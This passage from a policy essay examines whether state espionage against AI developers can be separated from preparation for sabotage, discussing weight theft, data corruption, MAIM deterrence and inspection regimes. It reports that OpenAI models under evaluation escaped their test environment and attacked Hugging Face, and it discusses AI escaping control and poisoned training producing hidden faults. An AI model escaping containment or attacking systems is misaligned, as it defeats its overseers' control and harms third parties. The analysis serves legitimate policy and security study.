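| 9 | UN norm on critical infrastructure | Only once there is damage | No | Yes |
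| 10 | Stronger encryption | Yes | No, it mainly costs spies | With difficulty |
| 11 | Accord on commercial theft | Partly | No, it does not limit attackers | Yes |

The four highest-ranked measures take effect slowly, so governments would have to adopt them before a crisis. A state whose spies are discovered during a crisis could do little to reassure its rival except use a hotline, and giving up the access would be more convincing than explaining its purpose.

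## What spying on AI infrastructure collects and what the same access could damage

The companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same kind of spying as armies, ministries and utilities. An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that computers adjust during training. AI infrastructure is everything a company uses to train and run its models, including data centres, chips, power and cooling, software, data and staff networks.

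### Why a rival would look

Foreign governments can test the models that companies release, but unreleased models are a better guide to how far ahead a rival is. Spying can give governments information about those models. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) warns that China's leaders may sometimes know more than the US government about OpenAI's newest work. Chinese agencies are free to spy on American companies, which American agencies don't do.

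A government may also want to know what a rival's military is doing with AI. Anthropic, another leading American AI company, has warned that the most dangerous model may be one "trained in secret and handed only to the People's Liberation Army" (China's military) and the Ministry of State Security. American officials who share this worry have a reason to look inside Chinese networks, because they can't test a secret model from outside. Chinese officials could reason the same way about American models.

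Safety gives a government a reason to spy on AI developers even in a country it doesn't expect to fight. An AI system that escaped its makers' control could harm people anywhere, and a company might keep a worrying test result to itself. Harris and Harris think nobody may be able to control an AI that is far more capable than humans at every task. A government that shares this fear would want to see a rival's test results.

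The newest reason to spy on AI infrastructure is to find out whether a rival can break one's encryption. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws come from the mathematics behind those methods, so they are as old as the methods themselves. They don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards from NIST, the US standards agency, and the companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

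The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the two companies did not name the affected algorithms. Three days earlier, the NSA had called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, though it and two other agencies said in a joint statement that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. A foreign government reading these statements could not tell whether the Americans can read its messages, or how long they have been able to.

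This gives other governments a strong motive for espionage, although that is an inference, since the companies' statement does not mention spying. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026), published in July, described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, and anyone could read about them. By contrast, a foreign government that wants the December findings has to steal them or make the same discoveries itself.

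A spy might want the findings only to learn which of their own government's systems to replace first, but the same findings could help that government read other countries' secrets. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. Stolen knowledge can therefore serve both defence and attack, even if the spy never accesses the company's machines again.

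### What a spy could learn and damage

Spies choose targets based on what they want to know. Staff messages might reveal that a company works for the armed forces, but only a copy of an unreleased model would let a rival test it thoroughly. The table's third column applies only if the intruder can change things as well as read them.

| Target | What a spy could learn | What damage the access might allow | How its discovery would look |
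|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff communications** | Plans, test results, worries about safety, military work | Deleted or forged messages; stolen passwords might open other systems | Ordinary espionage |
| **Code** | How the company builds, trains and tests its models | Faults that slow the work or spoil its results | Theft, unless the code has changed |
| **Training data** | What the models learn from | Missing data, or corrupted data that produces a faulty model | Theft, unless the data has changed |
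| **Stored model weights** | What the model can do, from running a copy | Loss or alteration of the model | Theft |
| **Systems that run training** | How large the current project is and how well it is going | Interrupted training, or a model with hidden faults | Espionage or preparation for attack |
| **Power and cooling controls** | Roughly how much computing the site does | A shutdown, and perhaps damaged equipment | Preparation for attack |

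A rival would naturally look in staff communications for most of what it wants to know, and an intruder there can do little direct damage. An intruder in the power and cooling controls could do serious damage but would learn little beyond the rough size of a project, which a government could often estimate from the buildings and the electricity supply. A company should therefore worry about an intruder in its cooling controls about as much as a water utility should worry about one in its pump controls.

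Intrusions into the systems that run training are the hardest to interpret. A spy has good reason to enter these systems because they hold some of the best evidence of a rival's progress, but a saboteur could also do some of the worst damage there.

### Permission to read and permission to change

An intruder who can copy files can usually delete them too, but an AI company can restrict access to its most valuable files more tightly. It might let hundreds of researchers use a model but allow only a few accounts to copy its weights, and even fewer to replace them.

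Protection against copying does not always protect against damage. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's security measures, lists ten controls, including limits on how much data can leave the network and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Limiting outgoing data makes the weights harder to steal, because they are a very large file, but does not stop a saboteur from deleting them where they are stored. An offline copy makes deletion much less damaging but does not prevent theft. Anthropic's public plans treat theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models as separate dangers.

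Permissions also help officials judge an intrusion, because they show what the intruder could do, regardless of intent. If an account could only read staff messages, the company can be fairly confident that nobody used it to corrupt a model.

This confidence has limits. The intruder may have had a second account or may get wider permissions later, and an intruder who controls the system that grants permissions effectively has all of them. Read and write access are also hard to separate where training happens, because training repeatedly changes the weights and some of the accounts that manage it need permission to do that.

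### Theft as a third purpose

An intruder at a water utility is probably there to spy or to prepare an attack. An intruder at an AI company may also be there to steal a model. This theft counts as cyber espionage, but the thief wants the model itself rather than the information about it that a government would use to measure a rival's progress.

Model weights are unusually attractive to steal because they are a finished product. A thief who copies them needs only suitable chips and software to run the model, whereas anyone using the F-35 fighter plans that hackers stole would still have to build an aircraft.

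The possibility of theft makes a discovered intrusion weaker evidence of an attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 intruders in AI companies' training systems are preparing attacks and 10 are measuring progress. The chance that any one of them is preparing an attack is 50%. If another 30 are there to steal, the chance falls to 20%. A company that finds an intruder then has less reason to fear sabotage but isn't much better off, because it is more likely to be losing its lead.

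Theft may also remove a reason for restraint. Lindsay expected spies to avoid sabotage because a failed attack would end their spying, but a thief who has already copied everything useful has less to lose. In a scenario that national security professionals described to Harris and Harris, an American company gets close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all tasks. China copies what it needs, then sabotages the company's further work in a way it can deny, while Chinese companies finish building the technology.

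Nobody has shown that this scenario has happened. A thief might also prefer to leave the company alone, since its next model will probably be better and worth stealing too. The thief would be most tempted to sabotage the company if the current model seemed good enough to win the race.

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into the developer's network, by training another model on its answers to questions. This is called distillation, and it has many legitimate uses. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies got around geographic restrictions and broke the terms of use, "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is weaker than an accusation of state theft,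 because a government can be aware of a campaign without directing it.

According to the commentary on Anthropic's risk report, Anthropic expects stealing the weights to become more attractive as it makes distillation and other routes harder. Better protection against distillation could therefore lead to more intrusions that a target might mistake for preparation for attack.

### Sabotage that nobody notices

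The Ukrainian electricity companies knew within minutes that someone was attacking them because the lights went out, but an AI company might not notice for months that someone had corrupted its training data. Training can continue normally and produce a model that is less capable or makes mistakes in particular situations. A US government commission on AI warned that "even small manipulations" of data or algorithms can have consequential effects, as international law experts Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen note in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*.

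Producing a particular fault this way is probably difficult. A saboteur would need to know a lot about how the company trains and tests its models, much as the makers of Stuxnet needed to know a lot about Iran's centrifuges. A crude change might have no effect, or might be obvious enough for the company's tests to catch.

Hidden sabotage can waste far more time than obvious sabotage. Suppose a company is training a model for 100 days and saves a copy of the model every day. If an attacker cuts the power for three days starting on day 60, the company loses those three days and at most one day of unsaved work. If the attacker instead corrupts the data on day 60 and the company finds out on day 100, it has to go back to the last good copy and repeat about 40 days of training. If it can't tell when the corruption began, it may have to start again and lose all 100 days.

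A spy who changes nothing can cause some of the same harm as sabotage. If technicians discover on day 100 that an intruder could have changed the data at any time since day 60, the company has to decide whether to trust the model, and it may repeat the last 40 days of training to be safe. Good records of every change to the data would let it avoid much of this work, provided the intruder could not alter the records too.

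Large AI projects often go wrong through ordinary errors, so engineers might mistake real sabotage for a bug. Officials who already fear a rival might do the opposite and blame a disappointing model on sabotage, as Acton expects them to do when military equipment fails.

### Private owners and unsettled rules

A government has the evidence it must judge when hackers enter its military network, but when they enter an AI company's network, the company holds that evidence. The company may not want customers, investors or officials to know about the breach. One former researcher told Harris and Harris that "the government doesn't really know what's going on in the labs". The company may also have to decide whether to watch or expel an intruder without knowing about a diplomatic crisis that makes the intrusion more dangerous.

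A rival government may not regard the companies as private. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, the former head of the NSA. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA. These companies also consulted the US government about what to say on cryptography. They have good reasons for these ties, including protection from foreign spies, but an official in Beijing might conclude that they are part of the American security state and treat them as military targets.

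States have had decades to learn how much spying on government ministries their rivals will tolerate, but no comparable custom exists for spying on AI companies. The Obama–Xi accord banned only commercial theft, so it does not clearly cover the theft of an AI model that could serve both companies and armed forces. The UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure that serves the public does not clearly cover a data centre that only trains future models.

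International law may allow sabotage as well as spying. Corn and Jensen, writing for the Lieber Institute, asked whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to develop AI. They concluded that this was unlikely to count as a use of force and that no rule of international law forbids cyber sabotage as such. Corrupting the data might still break the rule against intervening in another state's affairs if the United States meant to coerce China, for instance by dictating its choices, but China would have trouble proving what result the United States intended.

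Corn and Jensen say they are not advocating such operations, but a Chinese official who found an American intruder in a company's training data could cite their analysis as a reason to fear sabotage. The official would have a stronger reason in Harris and Harris, who recommend that an American AI project work with an offensive effort to disrupt similar projects abroad.

### How well the companies are protected

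Most public assessments concern American companies, and they are discouraging. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers and former state hackers, and concluded that China had "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American AI developers. Insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights. Their conclusion is an informed judgement more than an established fact, because outsiders can't check the anonymous insiders' claims and Harris and Harris were arguing for much tighter security.

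American data centres depend on Chinese factories for key components, and Harris and Harris say someone could compromise many of these components for surveillance or sabotage. A component that could do both would be as hard to interpret as an intruder in the training systems, and replacing it could take much longer than closing an account.

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on reviews that used a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND to measure how well a company protects its model weights from theft, tampering and exploitation. Level 3 should keep out criminals, while levels 4 and 5 are for defence against states. Two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to Faisal. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said this was well below what they would need against China.

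Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report. But Anthropic said in its August risk report that its protections did not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers using chains of new software flaws, and that no leading AI developer met that standard. Anthropic and its critics seem to disagree more about the rating than about whether a capable state could get in.

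A small test supports the same conclusion. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI. Rao (2026) explains in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that they did so as part of a bug-hunting programme, to help the company find its flaws. A state agency has far more people and money than Hacktron, but OpenAI's weights may be harder to reach than other parts of its systems because a company can guard them much more closely.

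The companies are trying to catch up on security. Constantin, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices, while Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for threats from its own employees. Anthropic has told investors that people have applied for its jobs under false identities, and that foreign states might pressure staff after they join. These precautions should make spying harder, but they do little to protect a data centre's cooling system.

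### Incidents in the United States and China

Much less public evidence exists of particular state intrusions than these warnings might suggest. Harris and Harris list several earlier cases in their April 2025 report. A Chinese hacking group sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, a former Google engineer took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and Chinese state-backed hackers obtained a Microsoft key that let them read data on its cloud servers. All three involve attempts to take information, and none shows anyone preparing to damage an AI project.

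In the best-known recent case, the authorities charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding a recording device in a conference room to capture conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The charge does not establish that a foreign state was involved, since a rival company or a private buyer might also want such recordings.

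On the Chinese side, the public evidence consists mainly of government accusations. The closest to an AI case came in April 2025, when Harbin police claimed that the NSA had attacked important organisations in China. *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents* (Chen, Master and Lee) reports that the alleged targets included Huawei. Huawei makes AI chips, but it also makes phones and telecommunications equipment, which would interest the NSA for other reasons.

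China's accusation about the Beijing Time centre, which is not an AI company, was more detailed. The Ministry of State Security said the NSA had used 42 specialised hacking tools there. Fortune (2025) noted that the ministry's post did not include its evidence, and an NSA official would neither confirm nor deny such allegations in Nextgov/FCW's *China accuses NSA of multi-year hack targeting its national time systems* (2025). An accusation about an AI company would be at least as hard for outsiders to check, since the company would also have trade secrets to protect.

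The German broadcaster DW reported that in July 2026 two OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where AI developers store and share code. No state had sent them, so investigators who asked only which government was responsible, and whether it wanted to spy, steal or destroy, would have missed the explanation.

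## Whether espionage on AI projects can be separated from preparation for sabotage

A state can reassure a rival by giving up some means of attack, but a prominent AI proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), depends on states keeping those means ready. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, published it in 2025. Under MAIM, if a state seems to be seeking dominance through superintelligence, its rivals threaten to sabotage its AI project before it succeeds. They would start with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyber attacks and finally physical attacks on data centres.

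The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers hold back because each could retaliate after an attack, but MAIM relies on acting first. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. The paper's main example of a step that would justify sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems develops the next generation of AI without human researchers.

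### A state that must both watch and threaten

Under MAIM, a state has to watch a rival's project closely enough to know when to act, and be able to disable the project. A state that proved it could only watch would give the rival less reason to hold back.

In the earlier invented example of a costly signal, a state that only wanted to spy gained 30 if its rival believed it, and lost 10 by giving up its means of attack. Suppose the state also relies on those means to deter the rival, and values that deterrent at 25. It would now lose 35 to gain 30, so it keeps them even though it would prefer never to use them, and the rival sees the same behavior it would see from an aggressor.

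The result depends on how much the deterrent is worth. If its value were below 20, the state would still gain by giving it up. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives reasons to think the value is low. Developers can restore a saved copy of a model if someone interferes with its training, so sabotage mostly causes delay. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In two war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but stopped neither. War games are weak evidence, but if sabotage achieves this little, states would lose less by giving up their access than MAIM implies.

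A state might instead spy through computer networks and use only missiles to threaten, so that it could truthfully promise that its hackers were only spying. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyber attacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. The argument concerns projects with strong defences, but the same problem would arise if a state chose to give up cyber sabotage, because its rival would have more reason to fear missiles even as it had less to fear from intruders.

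Hidden access is also hard to use as a threat. It deters a rival only if the rival believes it exists, but a state that revealed its access would lose it within hours. The state can only hint that it could somehow disable the rival's project, and the rival would then have reason to treat every spy it finds as part of that threat.

### The dispute over MAIM's espionage

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states could not watch each other well enough for MAIM to work. Chips and data centres are an unreliable guide to progress, which may also depend on better algorithms. A breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report it, and the work is spread across many companies and sites. A state could therefore sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

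Arnold adds that the espionage itself is destabilising. Each side would guard its project with extreme secrecy, and it is unclear whether either would tolerate the other's spying for the sake of stability. The United States and the Soviet Union tacitly allowed each other some spying, but botched missions still nearly caused dangerous escalation. Arnold also sees only "a fine line" between monitoring a rival's progress and stealing the secrets needed to overtake it.

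Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI work, nor do military hackers to develop attacks on AI data centres. Both activities are "their mandate even in low-stakes situations". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but blame the race to superintelligence, which would cause the same problem without MAIM.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks MAIM would create the spying, but it doesn't address how a target would react to finding a spy. If governments routinely both spy on AI projects and prepare to disrupt them, an official who finds an intruder has less reason to believe that the intruder is only watching.

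Theft makes espionage even harder to separate from sabotage. A reply defending MAIM, posted below Wildeford and Delaney's article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, describes stealing model weights as "arguably a type of maiming attack" because it narrows the gap between the two states. On this view, a spy who damages nothing can still defeat the purpose of the project. But the company would still have a working model, so a government that retaliated as if the model had been destroyed would be overreacting.

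MAIM's supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will eventually persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a step it can't see, and it could see the step only if the threat had already won it inspections. MIRI suggests deterring something easier to observe, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Espionage could then be less intrusive, because counting chips requires less access than finding out what they are doing.

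Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States protects its AI projects against sabotage, hides their progress and threatens massive retaliation. Better protection would make sabotage harder, but the secrecy would give a frightened rival more reason to break in.

### Watching from outside

A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't damage it, so the target doesn't have to trust the satellite's owner. The same was true of Cold War spy satellites.

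*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how much states can learn this way. A data centre drawing 10 megawatts holds about 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. A program that searched satellite images for data centres recognised all those above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

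Those results assume that nobody is hiding the building. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether states might put such sites under the sea, although it is unclear whether anyone could build one there large enough to train a leading model.

Sales records are better at showing who owns chips than where the chips are. Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but it identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Electricity records can reveal a large, steady load, but a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine produces one too. A foreign government would also need the utility's cooperation to see these records. If it broke into the utility's network instead,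 this would be the kind of intrusion that looks most like preparation for sabotage.

None of these methods shows what the chips are doing. In satellite images, a data centre where AI systems are designing their successors might look much like one where they answer customers' questions. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it is racing ahead. Officials could also underestimate a rival's progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because the company had needed far less money and infrastructure than its American competitors.

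Observing a data centre from outside, such as by satellite, does not give the observer access for a cyber attack, but knowing its location is useful for planning a missile strike. The target can tolerate this observation more easily than a hidden intruder, since it already knows that satellites pass overhead. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that arms control has relied on physical measurements that independent experts can confirm. No comparable test can show whether an AI system will cause harm.

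### Spying only on people and office networks

An agency that needs to know more could limit its spying to staff and their office computers. Plans and messages, unlike satellite images, might show that a company was about to hand its research over to AI systems, the step that MAIM's defenders most want to deter.

But the staff may not know how capable their next model will be. MIRI points out that developers have been unable to predict abilities such as finding software flaws, and that a model's abilities can grow considerably after training. A spy who read every message would share the staff's uncertainty. Arnold also expects governments to spread false information to make their progress look slower than it is.

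The remaining means of sabotage depend mostly on the company. If office accounts can't reach the training systems, an intruder who controls those accounts can do little to a model. But Hendrycks and Khoja consider security at most AI companies "remarkably lax", so a stolen office password might also work on the training systems. A recruited employee could be even more dangerous, because an engineer whose job includes changing the training code can damage it, whatever the foreign agency has promised.

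The target cannot confirm a general promise to spy only on offices, but it can check which accounts a particular intruder used and what those accounts could reach. If a company keeps its office and training networks separate, intruders find it harder to reach the models, and officials who discover a spy in the office network have less reason to fear sabotage.

### Pledging to stay out of training and power systems

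States could promise not to enter the systems that train models or the controls for their power and cooling. As under Acton's proposal for nuclear command systems, a target that found an intrusion could object without first working out its purpose.

A promise to stay out of a rival's systems would be easier to keep for power and cooling than for training. A state that only wants information would lose almost nothing by staying out of cooling controls, but the more it feared falling behind, the more tempted it would be to look in the training systems.

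MAIM's defenders think a state's survival could depend on a rival's AI project. In the example of the nuclear promise, the intruding state lost 50 if it was discovered. If access to the rival's training systems were worth 60, the state would break its promise even if it were certain to get caught. Better detection alone could not prevent that, so the intruder would also have to lose more when discovered.

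Whether a state has reason to keep its spies out of training and power systems depends partly on how the target would respond, which the United States has not made clear. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the lack of a clear American strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of AI systems as a significant gap. It recommends committing to specific responses, such as sanctions, and deliberately making the public version of the commitment less detailed. To support a pledge to stay out of training and power systems, the response to intrusions there would need to be harsher than the response to spying on office systems, because equal penalties would give spies no reason to keep to the office systems.

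Leaders can announce a pledge without deciding how to verify it. In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, but neither side explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

A pledge to stay out of these systems would also rule out much of the covert sabotage that MAIM threatens. A government could not honestly make that pledge while keeping hidden access to use if its rival got too far ahead.

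### Replacing secret intrusion with inspection

A government would have less reason to break into a rival's data centres if it could send inspectors or install meters there on terms the rival had accepted.

The simplest measurements don't require access to the computers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, notes that a data centre's power use, heat output and network capacity provide clues to what it is doing. A meter outside the building that has no connection to the controls can't alter a model inside. For sensitive sites, the draft suggests more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors.

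Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which AI chips stay in monitored buildings with tamper-proof cameras, and inspectors can rerun some of the owner's declared work to check whether the declaration was true. These more intrusive checks could help a rival distinguish the training of a new model from the ordinary use of an old one, which satellites can't do.

Some proposed tools, however, would be well suited to sabotage. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches for chips. Others would make chips depend on a licence to keep running. A rival that controlled or hacked such a system could stop a project more easily than most spies could. MAIM's supporters might welcome a switch that both sides knew about, but it would not separate monitoring from sabotage. To separate them, inspectors would need equipment that can only take measurements and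 that the host can test.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates site inspections as usable now, although they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Nobody can yet provide the highest level of assurance, which would combine short-notice visits with destructive tests on sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception.

Chinese and Western researchers are working together on verifying frontier AI. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss methods based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. They say the methods vary in maturity and that more research and testing are needed to find arrangements both countries would accept. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government in July 2026 to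 support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

The politics are less settled. In September 2026, the U.S. and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Within a week, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

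Even a strict inspection system would cover only the sites that inspectors knew about. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if nobody can find hidden sites, the system monitors only "the compute that actors choose to show". A state that suspected a secret data centre would probably keep spying, and two of the eight proposals list cyber or signals intelligence among the ways to look for one. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise expect verification to supplement espionage and sabotage, at least at first.

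### An intruder in the training system

Suppose a government learns that a rival state's hackers have spent two months in the system that schedules training runs at its leading AI company. The system assigns work to the chips and controls when each job starts and stops. Its records show how many chips a run uses and how long it has lasted, which a state measuring a rival's progress would want to know. But the account the hackers used could also stop a run or change its settings. Technicians have found no sign that the hackers did either.

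In the earlier invented example, 10 of 50 intruders in training systems were preparing attacks. Suppose that in ordinary times 5% of the other 40, who were measuring progress or stealing, would later turn to sabotage. That adds 2 to the 10 already preparing, so 12 of the 50, or 24%, pose a sabotage risk. Now suppose the company is about to start fully automated research, and half of the 40 would turn to sabotage to stop it. The share rises to 30 of 50, or 60%. The company's progress has made the intruders' access more dangerous, even though they have done nothing new. MAIM would have this effect by design, since under it states threaten sabotage at exactly this point.

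A saboteur could deny planning an attack, or promise to leave and not come back, as easily as a spy could. A full list of the rival's accounts, tools and ways in would be more useful, and the technicians could check it by withholding some of what they know. Suppose they have found four of the intruders' accounts but have mentioned only one. If the list includes the other three, the rival is probably being fairly open, since a rival that left out half its accounts at random would name all three only one time in eight. But a clever rival would leave out its best-hidden accounts, which the technicians are least likely to have found.

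The rival could also provide dated records of what its hackers did, so the company would know which parts of the training to examine. The company could rerun some of those parts from saved copies, much as inspectors would rerun declared work, and compare the results with the originals. If they matched, the company would have better evidence than the rival's word that nobody had tampered with those parts, though it still wouldn't know what the intruders would have done a month later.

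The rival's most convincing offer would be to give up its access in exchange for readings of power use and network traffic taken from outside the data centre, and to provide the same readings from its own sites. A state that mainly wanted to know the size of the project would still get much of the information it wanted, but one that wanted to be able to stop the project would lose that ability. A rival's willingness to make the exchange would therefore be some evidence that it was not preparing for sabotage. Refusal would prove less, because a state that followed MAIM might refuse in order to keep its deterrent, even if it had no wish to use it.

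The two governments may have a route for such a conversation. They agreed in September to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

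Bessent's description fits accidents better than espionage. If the intruder were an AI system acting without orders, like the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, its home government could warn the target before the target noticed the intrusion. The target would have good reason to believe the warning, since a state planning sabotage would not want to reveal its access.

The company should remove the intruders and check the model whatever explanation the rival offers. A believable explanation could persuade the government not to retaliate, but leaving the access open would still be unsafe.

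### Which kinds of separation survive

| Way of watching | What it reveals | Means of sabotage it leaves | Can the target check? | Does the separation survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Satellites and chip records** | Large sites and who owns chips | None by cyber attack, but locations for missiles | It has no need to | Yes |
| **People and office networks** | Plans and test results | Stolen passwords and recruited staff | Partly, once it finds the spy | Only if the company keeps its networks apart |
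| **Pledge on power and cooling** | Nothing | None unless the rival breaks it | Only breaches that it detects | Partly, since spies lose little |
| **Pledge on training systems** | Nothing | None unless the rival breaks it | Only breaches that it detects | Probably not in a close race |
| **Inspection that only measures** | Activity at declared sites | Knowledge of the site | Yes, by testing the equipment | Yes, at declared sites |
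| **Inspection with kill switches** | Activity at declared sites | The power to shut a project down | Yes | No |

Espionage can be separated from preparation for sabotage most reliably when the method of spying provides no means of sabotage, whatever the spy intends. A satellite is too far away to corrupt training data, a meter outside the building can't send commands, and an office account may not have permission to access a model. A secret intruder who can change a training run has the means of sabotage, even if they only want to watch.

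The most serious objection is that methods of watching that don't also prepare for sabotage, such as satellites and inspectors, reveal too little. They can't reliably find hidden sites or better algorithms, and they may miss the moment when AI systems take over the research. A state that thought its survival was at stake would use them and still break into the training systems. The most alarming intrusions would therefore continue, even if espionage could in principle be separated from sabotage.

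This objection is largely right if states try to deter automated research, because they would need to know what is happening inside a rival's project. It is weaker if they set the limit earlier, on the number of advanced chips in one place, as MIRI suggests, because they could then see most large violations from outside. MIRI accepts that stopping there would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. The limit would also become harder to monitor over time. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the computing needed for dangerous abilities, so a project that fills a visible data centre today might later fit in a building that satellites could not pick out.
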